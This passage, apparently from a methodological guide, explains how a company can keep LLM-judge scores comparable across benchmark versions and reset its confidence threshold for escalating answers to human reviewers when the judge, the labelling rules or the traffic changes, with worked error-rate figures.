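B's score falls by 3.4 points, from 94% to 90.6%, because the added items are harder. On the shared items, its score rises by 1.4 points because of the corrected labels. If a new judge, C, then scores 92% on the new version, it is 1.4 points better than B on that version, even though its score is lower than B's old 94%.

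The company can't correct every old score by subtracting 3.4 points. The added items might be easier for another judge, or the relabelled ones harder, so each judge needs its own comparison. The shared items are the clearest measure of change over time, provided the company scores every judge against the same labels.

The company should make the link before it retires the old judge, and save every verdict. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the Portuguese essays, but the provider withdrew access before the model could score the English ones. With saved verdicts, a team can rescore an old judge after correcting labels, but it can't get that judge's verdicts on new items.

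### Setting the escalation threshold again

The original threshold test covers only the judge and the kind of traffic in its labelled sample. A new judge may attach the same confidence to less reliable verdicts. Suppose a new judge grades the sample that the company used to set its threshold of 0.90 under the 10% error limit:

| Judge and threshold | Verdicts accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
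|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge, 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| New judge, 0.90 | 260 | 29 | 11.2% | 14.1% |
| New judge, 0.95 | 180 | 9 | 5.0% | 7.8% |

At the old threshold, the new judge accepts more verdicts and breaks the limit. The company has to raise the threshold to 0.95, which sends more answers to its reviewers.

A change in traffic can push the error rate among accepted verdicts above the limit even if the judge stays the same. If the judge is wrong on 2% of accepted delivery verdicts and 30% of accepted warranty verdicts, the overall error rate is 4.8% when warranties make up 10% of accepted verdicts. If a product recall raises their share to 40%, the overall rate rises to 13.2%.

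The amount of new human work depends on what has changed. If the judge changes but the traffic and rules don't, the company can have the new judge grade the existing labelled sample and repeat the test, as long as nobody tuned the judge on that sample. If the rules change, reviewers must first relabel the affected items. If the traffic changes, the company needs a new random sample, which the weekly audits can provide if it has saved the judge's confidence and each item's inclusion probability. Until it has enough labels, the company can send reviewers all warranty answers, or as many as they have time to read.
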